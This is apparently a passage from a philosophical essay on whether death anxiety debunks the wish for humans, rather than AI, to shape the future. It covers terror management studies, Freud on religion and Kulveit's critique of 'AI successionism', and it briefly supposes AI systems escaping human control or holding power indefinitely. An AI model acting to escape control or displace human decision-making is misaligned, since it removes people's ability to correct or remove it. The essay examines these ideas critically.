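The usual complaint about such arguments is that they commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. Kahane's example is a suggestion that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if this were true, anyone who wants to reject Marx's claims must still find something wrong with his arguments.

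Origins do sometimes matter, though. If a woman decides what to believe by tossing a coin and later remembers doing so, she should give the belief up, even though it may happen to be true, because she has no other reason to hold it. A mother who would admire her son whatever he did is not in a much better position. Marx's readers, by contrast, can examine his arguments.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, doubts that explaining what caused a belief does much on its own to discredit it. He believes, for example, that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it, so a critic has to say what is wrong with the cause.

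A belief is not discredited merely because the person would have held it even if it had been false. The philosopher Robert Nozick gives the example of a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. She still knows that he is well, because she is looking at him.

The fact that people hold a belief is evidence for it only if they are more likely to hold it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before we know what people think of it. If people would come to believe it 90% of the time whether it is true or false, their belief is no evidence either way, and the probability stays at 50%. If they would believe it 90% of the time when it is true but only 60% of the time when it is false, the odds become 90 to 60 and the probability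 rises to 60%, so a partly distorted source can still provide some evidence. Kahane similarly thinks that when a belief is only partly shaped by an influence that does not track the truth, people should lower their confidence in proportion instead of abandoning the belief.

### How much anxiety would have to explain

The causal premise requires an off-track cause to explain a belief so fully that it leaves no room for any cause that tracks the truth. Every belief has some irrelevant causes, so finding one is not enough. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, and that this does not count against relativity.

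A woman who has just had a serious diagnosis might start to think, for the first time, about what her town will be like in fifty years. Fear made her think about it, but she may then notice good reasons to care, and those reasons may be why she still cares ten years later. Kahane contrasts this with rationalisation, in which the wish to reach a conclusion also controls which reasons seem convincing. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, but one sign of honest reasoning would be that she sometimes rejects bad arguments for her own side.

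Experiments with death reminders could show that anxiety makes people want human authorship more, but even consistent results could not establish that the desire originates in anxiety. Evidence for that premise would have to come from people with very little fear of death, who should hardly care whether humans shape the future if the premise is true. A survey could look for this pattern, though such people are probably unusual in other ways too.

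Kahane argues that it does not matter which evolutionary explanation of a belief is right, as long as some explanation of that kind is and none of the likely ones tracks the truth. A debunker who gives up on death anxiety could therefore attribute the value to distinctiveness threat or loyalty to one's own group. Failed replications of terror management experiments are not a full answer to the debunker, so people who want humans to author their future also need to know whether the other likely causes are any better at picking out what is worth wanting.

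### What a value could be off track from

A belief in human uniqueness that comes from fear of death may not track the truth, because the fear has no effect on whether a machine can write a poem that moves people. If a woman learns that anxiety helped convince her that no machine could write one, the sensible response is to read some machine-written poems and check.

She cannot check a value in the same way. To say that anxiety leads people away from the truth about who should shape the future, a debunker needs some idea of what would make an answer true. Philosophers disagree about whether anything makes such an answer true apart from what people care about.

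Moral realists (Kahane calls them objectivists) think that some things are worth wanting whether or not anyone wants them. If they accept the causal premise, their problem is that the belief in the value of human authorship would have been favoured whether or not it was true. Evolution favoured animals that avoided death, and cultures then developed beliefs that made the knowledge of death bearable.

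A realist could reply that emotions sometimes detect what matters. A child's fear of a growling dog is a fairly good guide to danger. If death is bad because it ends something valuable, then fear of death responds to a real loss, and so may the wish for good things to last. But this argument defends the wish for humanity to survive much better than the wish for humans to be in charge. Kahane quotes Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter, who argue that evolution would make people care more about their own deaths than about other people's, whether or not they had any special reason to. So a realist can't assume that fear of one's own death is a good guide to how bad that death is.

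Anyone who argues that an origin in death anxiety discredits the value faces a difficulty too. If she has no view about who should shape the future, she cannot say that anxiety leads people to the wrong answer, only that she knows of no reason why it should lead them to the right one. If she does have a view, it also has a cause, and she has to explain why that cause is more trustworthy than death anxiety.

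The argument has little force against people who think that values rest on our attitudes. If value comes from what people ultimately care about, there is no independent fact that their deepest concerns could get wrong. Kahane concludes that debunking arguments in ethics work only against objectivists, and says that Bernard Williams, who rejected objectivism, would have no reason to be impressed by them. Williams's position is relevant here because he imagined the humans who resist benevolent aliens. Vavova also notes in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that evolutionary versions of the argument typically target realism.

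As Kahane notices, this has an odd consequence. A woman who was unjustified in wanting humans to author their future could become justified by changing her mind about the nature of value, without learning anything new about humans or machines. Sharon Street accepts that the argument leads realists to scepticism, and takes this as a reason to reject realism. Richard Joyce, who thinks that moral claims are meant to describe independent facts, concludes that our moral beliefs are unjustified but that we might keep them as a useful fiction.

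The origin of a value can still matter to someone who rejects realism about value. A man may want humans in charge only because he half believes that he will somehow be there to enjoy it. If he stops believing this, he no longer has any reason to want humans in charge, whether or not realism is true.

Origins can also matter because people care about them. A surgeon who discovers that she chose medicine only to please her father may be appalled and resign, or she may not mind and keep operating. If values depend on attitudes, her considered reaction determines whether surgery is still one of her values. People who learned that their wish for a human-authored future came from fear of death could apply the same test.

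### What other support remains

The third premise is that the belief has no independent support. Scheffler's argument about projects that need future people and Williams's defence of loyalty to humans might each provide some. The belief also has practical support, because people can vote out or overthrow a bad human government, and even a dictator eventually dies, whereas an AI system might stay in power indefinitely.

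Some of this support may be less independent than it seems. Kahane imagines someone who defends an intuition by appealing to the Categorical Imperative, Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. If she accepted the principle because it agreed with her intuitions, she cannot use it to defend them. Scheffler relies on readers' dismay at a world without children, and Williams relies on their urge to side with the human resistance. If fear of death produces these reactions, the arguments lose some force.

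This objection doesn't apply to the immortal cancer researcher imagined earlier, because her work would be pointless without patients however she felt about death. It doesn't apply to the practical reasons either, since whether people could remove an AI government is a question of fact. The third premise is therefore false for anyone who wants humans in charge because machines might be dangerous or impossible to remove.

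Some people would want humans to make the decisions even if AI systems made them better and humans could dismiss those systems at any time. They may have only intuition to appeal to, and Kahane thinks debunking works best against views like this. People normally look for further reasons for a view because it already seems right to them. If the intuition turns out to be worthless, he suggests, they have no reason to look.

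He also distinguishes whether a belief is justified from whether it could be. A teenager who has never thought about the matter, and wants human rule only because death frightens him, may have no justification now, but he could gain one next week by reading a good argument. The debunker would have been right about the teenager's original belief, but that would not weaken the argument.

### The comparison with religion

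People have explained religion by fear since ancient times, so religion is a good test case for what such explanations can show. The Roman poet Lucretius thought that the dangers of life led people to believe in gods, and that this belief then made them more afraid. Later writers mostly thought that religion relieved the fear that produced it.

The most famous version is that of Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. The Library of Congress' *Future of an Illusion* quotes his description of religious ideas as "fulfillments of the oldest, strongest and most urgent wishes of mankind". He thought a child's feeling of helplessness creates a wish for a powerful and just father, and that adults form their idea of God from the same wish.

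Freud called religious ideas illusions, meaning beliefs that people hold because they want them to be true. No Subject's *Future of an Illusion* uses his own examples to distinguish illusions from errors. Aristotle's belief that vermin develop out of dung was an error, whereas the claim of some nationalists that only the "Indo-Germanic race" could be civilised was an illusion. An illusion need not be false. Freud (1928), in *The Future of an Illusion*, gives the example of a poor girl who believes that a prince will come and marry her, which has occasionally happened. He still thought that religious doctrines lacked evidence, and that societies should justify their laws by social necessity instead of faith.

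Believers can accept Freud's whole account of what causes their belief and still reject his conclusion. The Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that God might have given people a longing for a divine father so that they would come to believe in him. In that case the wish would lead people to a true belief. Kahane similarly argues that Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher who trusted the beliefs that come naturally to people, was reasonable to do so if a good and all-knowing God designed the human mind. Freud's argument therefore works only if no god arranged for people to have these wishes, which is part of what he and the believer disagree about.

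Freud and Becker both thought that fear and helplessness lay behind religion. Freud hoped that people would outgrow it, but Becker called it "the 'best' illusion under which to live" and saw nationalism, art and science as substitutes for it. Their disagreement must have come from other beliefs, for example about whether people can live well without comfort.

There is little evidence for the causal claim itself. In *The religious correlates of death anxiety*, Jong, Ross and colleagues collected 202 results from 100 studies of religiosity and fear of death. Of these, 106 showed no significant relationship, 60 showed that more religious people were less afraid, and 36 showed that they were more afraid. The average correlation was −0.06, so religiosity accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in fear.

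A weak average link between fear of death and religious belief does not refute fear-based theories, because they predict a curve. If fear draws people towards religion, the most frightened nonbelievers should be the most drawn to it. If faith then relieves fear, the firmest believers should be the least afraid. Fear should therefore be highest among people in the middle. Of the 11 studies that tested for this pattern, 10 found some support. In one study of 320 people, those who called themselves "slightly" or "somewhat" religious feared death most, and the extremely religious and the anti-religious feared it least, but those last two groups had only 9 and 14 members.

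Even a clear curve would not prove that fear creates belief. Terror management theory predicts the same shape because it holds that any firm worldview, including atheism, protects people from fear. Religion may also cause some of the fear, as one of the researchers in the review suggested. People who believe a little may worry about divine judgement without being confident that they will pass. On average, only about 13% of the studies' participants were nonreligious, so the nonreligious side of the curve is hard to see. The premise that fear causes religious belief is still uncertain after two thousand years of argument and a hundred studies.

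Cognition and Culture's *Is the spell broken?* shows that a critic of religion need not appeal to fear. It applies Kahane's form of argument to religious belief with a different cause, the ordinary mental habits that evolution gave people. Someone who wants to debunk the value of a human-authored future has the same fallback.

The argument's distinction between two kinds of belief also applies within religion. Freud's explanation casts doubt on belief in heaven much as an explanation from anxiety casts doubt on belief in human uniqueness, because each belief could be false however comforting it is. It casts far less doubt on the belief that Christians should feed the hungry. A woman who stopped believing in heaven after reading Freud would lose one reason for working in a soup kitchen, but people's hunger would still be a reason to work there.

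### What else the argument would discredit

If an origin in death anxiety discredits a value, terror management theory discredits many values, including love, because it counts close relationships among the defences against fear of death. It also counts the cultural standards on which people base their self-esteem, and these include defending democracy in a democratic country and tolerance in a liberal one.

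In *Tales from the Crypt*, Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski (1998) repeat that worldviews are fictions and add that all of them are fundamentally religious, especially those that claim not to be. Their examples are the atheist communists who filed past Lenin's embalmed body and the American dollar, which carries the words "In God We Trust". They also say that there are no absolute standards for telling good from evil.

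These conclusions do not follow from the fear of death. Solomon and colleagues reach them mainly by pointing out that cultures disagree and that nobody can confirm a whole worldview beyond doubt. But a worldview can be wrong as a whole and still contain many true beliefs. Solomon and colleagues begin their own account with Darwin's theory of evolution, which they clearly think is true and which is part of many modern people's worldview.

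The theory also applies to the people who hold it. A psychologist, like other academics, may hope that her theory will outlive her, which is a desire for symbolic immortality. If that motive discredited whatever it produced, it would discredit terror management theory, and with it the first premise of the debunking argument.

Freud faced a similar problem and exempted science. Vallet, in *Future of an Illusion, The*, quotes his insistence that "our science is not an illusion". The exemption is reasonable even if scientists' motives are no purer than other people's, because other scientists can check their results. A chemist who wants to be remembered forever will get her wish only if other laboratories can repeat her results.

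This answer works for factual beliefs that people can check, but not obviously for love or tolerance. Most of us would think it confused to ask a widow whether her love for her husband had tracked an independent fact. If an origin in the fear of death does not discredit love, because love never needed to track such a fact, the same may be true of the wish for a human-authored future.

A debunker could accept all this and conclude that our values are unjustified. Kahane thinks such arguments tend to lead there. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, explains traditional views on abortion and euthanasia as a residue of Christianity, but Friedrich Nietzsche would have said the same of Singer's concern for everyone's welfare. Evolution also explains why people think that pain is bad and that they should help others at all. Kahane doubts that debunking can remove only a few unwelcome values. If it works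 at all, he expects it to overturn very many.

### The wish for AI successors

The view that machines should inherit the future can also be explained without asking whether it is right. Terror management theory offers one explanation, since someone who thinks of AI systems as humanity's children can hope to live on through them. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, gives another in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He uses "successionism" for ideologies that present the replacement of humanity by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable, and he asks why such ideas spread, setting aside whether they are true.

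He answers that thinking about AI is painful, and that ideas which relieve the pain have an advantage. Most people who build powerful AI systems know the argument that such systems could escape human control, but they also want to see themselves as heroes. Others feel sad that machines may make human achievements irrelevant, dread human extinction, or do not want to end up on the losing side of history. Most have also grown up believing that technological progress is good. Successionism relieves all these tensions because, on that view, the builders are heroes and the future will be splendid.

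According to Kulveit, people assemble the ideology from ideas that are already popular. Some are about how cruel and irrational humans are. Others compare a preference for humans to racism or describe AI systems as our children, as Hans Moravec did. Still others present the outcome as a law of history.

Kulveit's explanation of successionism closely resembles the debunking argument about human authorship. Both explain a view about the future by its power to relieve distress, though the main cause Kulveit gives is conflict between a person's beliefs, not fear of death. He openly considers successionism false and dangerous, and he lists some direct objections in an appendix. One is that humanity is far from the limits of its wisdom, so any decision to hand over to machines should wait for wiser people.

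In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that someone could write much the same post about AI safety. He thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and described the post as a new weapon in a quarrel between two camps. Another reader mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that worrying about AI appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they possess an important secret. A third wondered whether being nearly certain of disaster might be comfortable, because further bad news would hardly hurt.

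Kulveit accepted part of this. He agreed that he could have used several ideologies as examples, and said that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. This admission damages the case for debunking, because if an explanation weakens true and false views alike, the fact that it has weakened a view is no evidence against that view.

### Whether the debunker can break the symmetry

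Kulveit tried to show that successionism is a special case. He argued that it does not help people predict events, control the physical world or coordinate with each other, so its usefulness can't explain why it spreads. He also said that almost no philosophers endorse it, and that competent philosophers who examine the arguments find clear mistakes in them.

The point about usefulness applies equally to the wish for human authorship, which also predicts nothing. If Kulveit is right about the mistakes, they are a good reason to reject successionism, but that reason doesn't depend on his explanation. Someone who had never heard the explanation could find the same mistakes and reach the same verdict.

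Another way to break the symmetry would be to show that one side's motives distort its judgement more. Kulveit expects the pressure to be greatest among people close to AI development. If successionism were much more common among AI builders than among equally well-informed outsiders, that would be some evidence that the builders are using it to relieve their own discomfort. But outsiders have interests too, since a novelist or a lawyer stands to gain from a future where human novelists and lawyers still matter.

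Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines the habit of dismissing people's views by attributing biases to them. As his title implies, those who do this may be biased too. A supporter of human authorship who dismisses successionists as comforting themselves should at least ask what comfort she takes from her own view.

Many more people probably want their children to inherit the world than want machines to, but if this preference comes from fear of death, its popularity is very weak evidence that it is justified. Kahane quotes Derek Parfit's argument that if evolution would have given everyone an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it justified. Fear of death is nearly universal, so it could likewise produce broad agreement about human authorship whether or not that value was justified.

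Agreement on a value can matter even when it is not evidence for the value. If a town votes against a motorway out of sentimental attachment to a wood, the vote does not show that the wood is valuable, but the council should still not build the road. People's wishes about their own future carry weight because the future is theirs, even when the wishes have undignified causes. Each successionist's wishes count as much as anyone else's. This supports preserving human authorship for as long as most people want it, but gives them no reason to keep wanting it.

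Successionists can't avoid this objection by claiming to have wider sympathies. Kahane imagines a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his backyard, and a critic who says that in fairness he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, the critic's version is pointless too. Likewise, someone who says that we should extend our concern for humans to AI systems is relying on that concern. If its origins discredit it, they discredit the extension too.

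If nobody can show that the origin of one side's view discredits it more than the other's, neither side can use how obvious its view feels as evidence. They would then have to argue about facts, such as whether AI systems can suffer or whether people could correct them, and about which values they would keep after learning where those values came from.

Humans can always hand control of the future to machines later, but they may never get it back once they do. That is a reason to wait, wherever people's preferences come from, and it would appeal even to a successionist who was unsure of his motives. It would not persuade one who expected humans to destroy themselves in the meantime.

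## What it would mean if death anxiety explained only the strength of the value

The debunking argument works only if death anxiety is the reason people want humans to author their future. A more modest and more plausible claim is that people want this for other reasons, and fear of death makes them want it more. If that is all the fear does, it does not discredit the value, but people may still have reason to change how they act on it.

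The origin claim is that people hold a value only because of death anxiety. The strength claim is that they would hold it anyway, and that death anxiety only makes them hold it more strongly. Both claims are about what sustains the value now, not what first drew a person's attention to it.

### What a difference between groups can show

In the simplest model, the strength of a person's attachment to a value is *b* + *c* × *A*, where *A* is how anxious the person is about death, *c* is how much each unit of anxiety adds, and *b* is the strength that would remain if the anxiety vanished. The origin claim implies that *b* is zero, while the strength claim implies that *b* and *c* are both above zero.

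A death-reminder experiment compares two groups that should differ, on average, only in *A*. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels *b* and leaves *c* times the extra anxiety. The difference can therefore show that anxiety adds something, but not what people would value without it.

Ratings of the essay on human uniqueness are a useful example, although they measure a belief and not the wish for a human-authored future. People who had written about dental pain gave the essay an average of 5.80 on a 9-point scale in the original experiment and 5.67 when Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues repeated it in Barcelona. Both averages are above the midpoint of 5, so readers leaned towards the essay even without a reminder of death. Writing about death raised the average by about 1.3 points in the original, but only to 5.84 in Barcelona. The original result, if it is real, means that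 the reminder raised ratings that were already favourable. The data therefore support at most a claim about the strength of the belief, and the replication gives little support even to that.

The lean was slight, though, and part of it may have come from liking the essay's author. When asked how much they agreed with the essay, the Barcelona students who had written about dental pain averaged 5.44, with a margin of error of about 0.65, so they may have been evenly divided on that question.

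Average ratings also don't show whether individual readers changed sides. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the increase in the original experiment would have raised the share of readers above the midpoint from about three-quarters to about 95%, so the reminder would have determined whether roughly one reader in five favoured the essay. The increase in Barcelona would have raised the share only from about 64% to 67%. A researcher would have to ask the same people twice to find out who changed sides.

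### The reply that death anxiety is always at work

A terror management theorist can reply that the dental-pain group was never free of death anxiety. Pyszczynski, Solomon and colleagues write in *Why do people need self-esteem?* of an "omnipresent potential for anxiety" that comes from knowing one will die. People who write about toothache still know they will die, and have spent their lives building defences against that knowledge, so *A* is above zero in both groups. Comparing the groups shows the effect of extra death anxiety, but not what the rating would be without any. The rating of 5.80 could therefore come entirely from *c* × *A*.

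This is a good reply, so favourable ratings in the comparison group do not refute the origin claim. They do not support it either, because everyone in both groups knows that they will die.

Theorists also need evidence that awareness of death makes people anxious. *Putting the Terror in Terror Management Theory* reports that hundreds of studies had supported the theory before much research tested this central assumption.

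Better evidence would come from people with little fear of death, such as those who score low on questionnaires about it. Dolan (2024), in *How are ideological rigidity and political conservatism connected to death anxiety?*, describes a study of 134 students and 199 people recruited online. Dogmatic people were not consistently less afraid of death than others. Socially conservative people were less afraid, perhaps because many of them were religious.

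Such correlations are as hard to interpret as those between religion and fear of death. A calm person with firm convictions might never have feared death, or might be calm because of those convictions.

Treating death anxiety could help researchers avoid this problem. Fitzpatrick (2024), in *Exploring the Potential Psychological Benefits of a Death Reflection Manipulation-Based Intervention*, reviewed psychological treatments for working-age adults and found several kinds that reduced death anxiety. Researchers could randomly assign people to treatment or a waiting list and ask them, before and afterwards, how much they want humans to author their future. If the origin claim is true, the wish should fade as the treatment works. If the wish weakens only a little, the strength claim is more likely. If it does not change although the fear has clearly fallen, neither claim has much support.

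A second group is people whose self-esteem or faith already protects them. Wright (2024), in *Memento Mori*, cites an experiment in which persuading people that there is an afterlife stopped a death reminder from making them seek more self-esteem. A confident believer may show no reaction to a death reminder and still want humans in charge as much as anyone else, so her lack of reaction does not necessarily mean that she does not need that value. Testing the origin claim requires knowing how strongly she held the value before the reminder.

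Even if someone with little death anxiety strongly valued human authorship, a theorist could say that this value is part of what protects her from the anxiety. Researchers would therefore need to study people whose protection clearly comes from elsewhere, such as believers whose hope of heaven does not depend on who governs the earth. If these believers value human authorship as much as frightened nonbelievers do, that would count against the claim that the value originates in death anxiety, unless their religion gives them a separate reason to hold it.

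A third group is people who have come to terms with dying. In *Contemplative Practice and Responses to Mortality Salience*, Puvia, Simione and colleagues (2026) compared 24 long-term meditators in northern Iran with 31 non-meditators. The meditators came from a tradition within Sufism, the mystical branch of Islam, which treats death as a reunion with God. Everyone wrote about death, and before and afterwards took an indirect test of whether they felt more positively about themselves or others.

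After the reminder of death, only the non-meditators became more favourable towards others, which the researchers interpret as a defence. The meditators were less anxious, although death-related words came to mind more readily for them. This suggests that thoughts of death can come to mind easily without leading to defence.

The study was small and not preregistered, and nobody wrote about another subject for comparison, so the change among non-meditators could have come from taking the test twice. The meditators were also mostly men, and the non-meditators mostly women. The meditators still had strong commitments, having followed a demanding religious practice for 16 years on average. This shows that people can be calm about death and still care intensely about something larger than themselves, but a terror management theorist would point out that the practice may keep them calm. Meditators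 who disagree about the future of AI would be more informative, because their views on AI are less likely to be the source of their calm.

### What a strength effect should change

If death anxiety explains only how strongly people value human authorship, they have the same reasons for valuing it as before and need not stop. But they may have been wrong about how much to give up for it. Similarly, a father who worries too much about his daughter's safety still has reason to care about it, but he may have misjudged how much of her freedom to sacrifice.

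The strength of a value affects how much people will give up for it, how urgently they act and how harshly they judge those who disagree. Death anxiety could distort each of these to a different degree.

Urgency should depend mainly on the facts of the decision. If a government is about to hand a decision permanently to an AI system, opponents have good reason to act this week, however calm they are. If the handover is twenty years away and easy to reverse, opponents' feeling that time is running out may have more to do with their own lifespan than with the decision. People can check this by asking what they would lose by waiting a month.

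Harshness deserves the most suspicion, because fear of death may increase it even when the people being judged are no more stupid or wicked than before. In the experiment with judges, those who had written about death set bail roughly nine times as high for the same woman and the same offence. If the effect was real, no fact about the case justified the difference. Someone who feels contempt for people who welcome AI government might similarly ask whether their arguments have become worse or whether something, such as a funeral, has recently reminded him of death.

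How much to trade is harder, because every trade needs a price and no obvious fact fixes the right one.

### An invented trade-off

In an invented example, a town must choose whether an elected board or an AI system will set its health budget. The AI system would do it better, so each resident could expect some extra months of healthy life. Ruth, a resident, would ordinarily give up as many as four of those months to keep the decision with humans, but in the week after her brother's funeral she would give up as many as ten.

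Ruth's two answers lead to the same choice in many cases. In either mood, she prefers the board if the AI system offers two extra months, and the AI system if it offers a year. Her anxiety changes her choice only when the benefit is between four and ten months.

Fear of death could also make the extra months seem more precious. Suppose that on an ordinary day she values human control at 4 units and a healthy month at 1, so she would give up as many as four months to keep human control. If the funeral raises the value of control to 10 and leaves the value of a month unchanged, she would give up as many as ten. But if it also doubles the value of a month, the limit is 10 ÷ 2, or five months. Her feelings about human control would be two and a half times as strong, but her choices would hardly change. An experiment in which people only rate how much they value human control would not detect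 this.

Ruth's calm answer deserves more weight only if the funeral gave her no new information about who should set health budgets. Fear can distort judgement, but calm people can be complacent. A man who thinks about fire insurance only after his neighbour's house burns down may judge the risk better that week than he did in the years before.

She could find out by looking for a reason behind the extra six months. The funeral may have made her notice that a dissolved board would be almost impossible to restore. That reason is just as good when she is calm, so she should raise her calm figure to reflect it. If she finds no such reason, and the higher figure disappears with the grief, she should use the lower one. If some of the difference remains unexplained after reflection, she can treat anything between four and ten months as a close call and ask for a trial period with the AI system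 before the town commits.

### Whether facing death shows people what matters

Many people would trust Ruth's answer after the funeral because she had been thinking about death. On this view, money and status distract people in everyday life, and facing death reminds them what they care about. Some survivors of near-death experiences report that they became less interested in possessions and more concerned for others. If this view is right, a death reminder that strengthens a value may correct a mistake.

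In *Greed, Death, and Values*, Cozzolino, Staples and colleagues (2004) tried to reproduce this change in a laboratory. They thought the usual two questions about death were too abstract, so they designed a procedure called death reflection. Participants imagine waking on the twentieth floor of a burning building, failing to escape, and dying. They then describe what they felt, how they would handle the final moments, the life they had led until then, and how their family would react.

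The researchers measured greed with raffle tickets for a $100 gift certificate. Each student found an envelope of tickets, took as many as seemed fair, and left the rest, supposedly for later participants. A questionnaire had already measured how much students cared about money, fame and beauty (which psychologists call extrinsic values) compared with self-acceptance, friendship and community (intrinsic values).

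In the first study, of 48 students, those with strongly extrinsic values took about 2.6 fewer tickets after death reflection than after imagining a pleasant day out. In the second, all 56 students read about the fire, then answered either the questions about their lives or questions about matters such as the page's typography. Strongly extrinsic students took about three fewer tickets if they had answered the questions about their lives, a difference that just missed significance. Reading about the fire was evidently not enough by itself to make them take fewer tickets.

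The third study, of 90 students, compared death reflection with a standard death reminder and with writing about favourite music. Strongly extrinsic students took about 3.5 fewer tickets after death reflection than after the standard reminder. Cozzolino and his co-authors concluded that the standard reminder had made these students greedier and death reflection had made them less greedy, but neither group differed reliably from the students who had written about music. The study shows that the two ways of thinking about death had different effects, but not how much each contributed to the gap.

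Students with less extrinsic values took slightly more tickets after death reflection in all three studies. None of these increases was significant, but if they are real, death reflection may weaken people's commitment to whatever values they already held, rather than simply showing them that generosity matters.

Some later work supports the original finding. Cozzolino, Sheldon and colleagues (2009) found in *Limited time perspective, values, and greed* that imagining a limited future also reduced greed in people with extrinsic values. Huang, Huang and Jiang (2018) report in *The Impact of Death-Related Media Information on Consumer Value Orientation* that media coverage of other people's deaths shifted consumers towards intrinsic values, while thinking about their own death had the opposite effect. They attribute the difference to anxiety, which news of a stranger's death rarely causes.

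These two lines of research conflict on one point. In the media studies, death-related information had the same effects as a standard reminder of death once people saw it as relevant to themselves. Imagining one's own death in a fire is clearly relevant to oneself, yet it apparently made people less greedy. Both results could be right if the questions about one's life and family explain the different effect, as the second raffle study suggests.

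In one of the three experiments in *Specific and Individuated Death Reflection Fosters Identity Integration* (Blackie, Cozzolino and Sedikides, 2016), people who had gone through death reflection treated self-serving and other-serving values as equally important principles in life. If Ruth reacted like this, she might give more weight both to her own health and to the town's self-government, but that would not determine how many months she should give up.

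The attempts at replication are less encouraging. *An antidote to fear* (Canning, 2020) repeated the comparison between death reflection and the standard reminder with a larger sample and found no significant effect on greed. In Wright's experiment, 226 people completed a death reflection task, a standard reminder or questions about the dentist. They later read about a man arrested for heckling the royal family at Queen Elizabeth II's funeral procession. The standard reminder had no effect on support for the monarchy or on the fine people proposed. After death reflection, support for the monarchy averaged 4.2 out of 7 with a delay and 3.3 without one.

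That pattern looks like worldview defence, which death reflection was supposed to replace with personal growth. Only one of several measures showed it, so it may be due to chance. Reading about a funeral may also have acted as a second death reminder. Fitzpatrick tested an extended version of death reflection over several weeks and found "at best, modest effects" on well-being and attitudes to death.

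There is no reliable evidence that death reflection makes people wiser or less greedy. But the concept is still useful, because it distinguishes thinking about death from being frightened by it.

### Calm reflection as a test

*Mortality salience and helping behavior amidst public crisis* describes death anxiety as "hot" and death reflection as "cool". But the burning-building scenario used to prompt death reflection can provoke strong emotion. Some of the students reported goose bumps or a racing heart, and one had to fight back tears. In the third raffle study, negative emotions took up 19% of what people wrote after death reflection and 17% after the standard reminder. A test of calm reflection would need a gentler procedure.

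Researchers could ask people the question about the health budget on an ordinary day, then have them talk about their own deaths over several weeks with a hospice chaplain or someone else experienced in such conversations. The sessions could cover what they have done with their lives, what they regret and what they hope will continue without them. Once questionnaires show that people can think about death without distress, the researchers would ask the question again and have them explain any change in their answers. A comparison group should spend as long discussing something else that matters, such as retirement, because weeks of serious conversation about anything may change people's minds.

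If people still want humans to decide, and would give up about as many months for it as before, their wish probably does not depend on fear. If they still want it but would give up fewer months, the result fits the claim that death anxiety explains only the strength of the value. If most of them no longer care, it becomes more plausible that the value came from death anxiety, and they have reason to ask why they held it.

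Failing the test would not prove that the value was mistaken. A man who accepts that he will soon die may lose interest in elections because he will not live under the next government, but the result still matters to everyone else. Calm can also come from resignation, and a resigned person may stop caring about things that deserve care.

Passing the test also wouldn't prove that the value came from something other than fear. People may face death calmly only because they believe humans will go on shaping the future. To check, the researchers could ask them to imagine, while still calm, that AI systems will make all the important decisions after they die. If the old fear comes back, the value was probably helping to keep it away. If they feel only sorrow or anger, they probably had other reasons for caring.

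A value can also survive calm reflection and still be wrong. A plantation owner in 1800 might have calmly accepted his own death and still wanted his sons to inherit his slaves. That wish was wrong because of what it did to the slaves, and he could have thought about his own death for years without noticing the harm.
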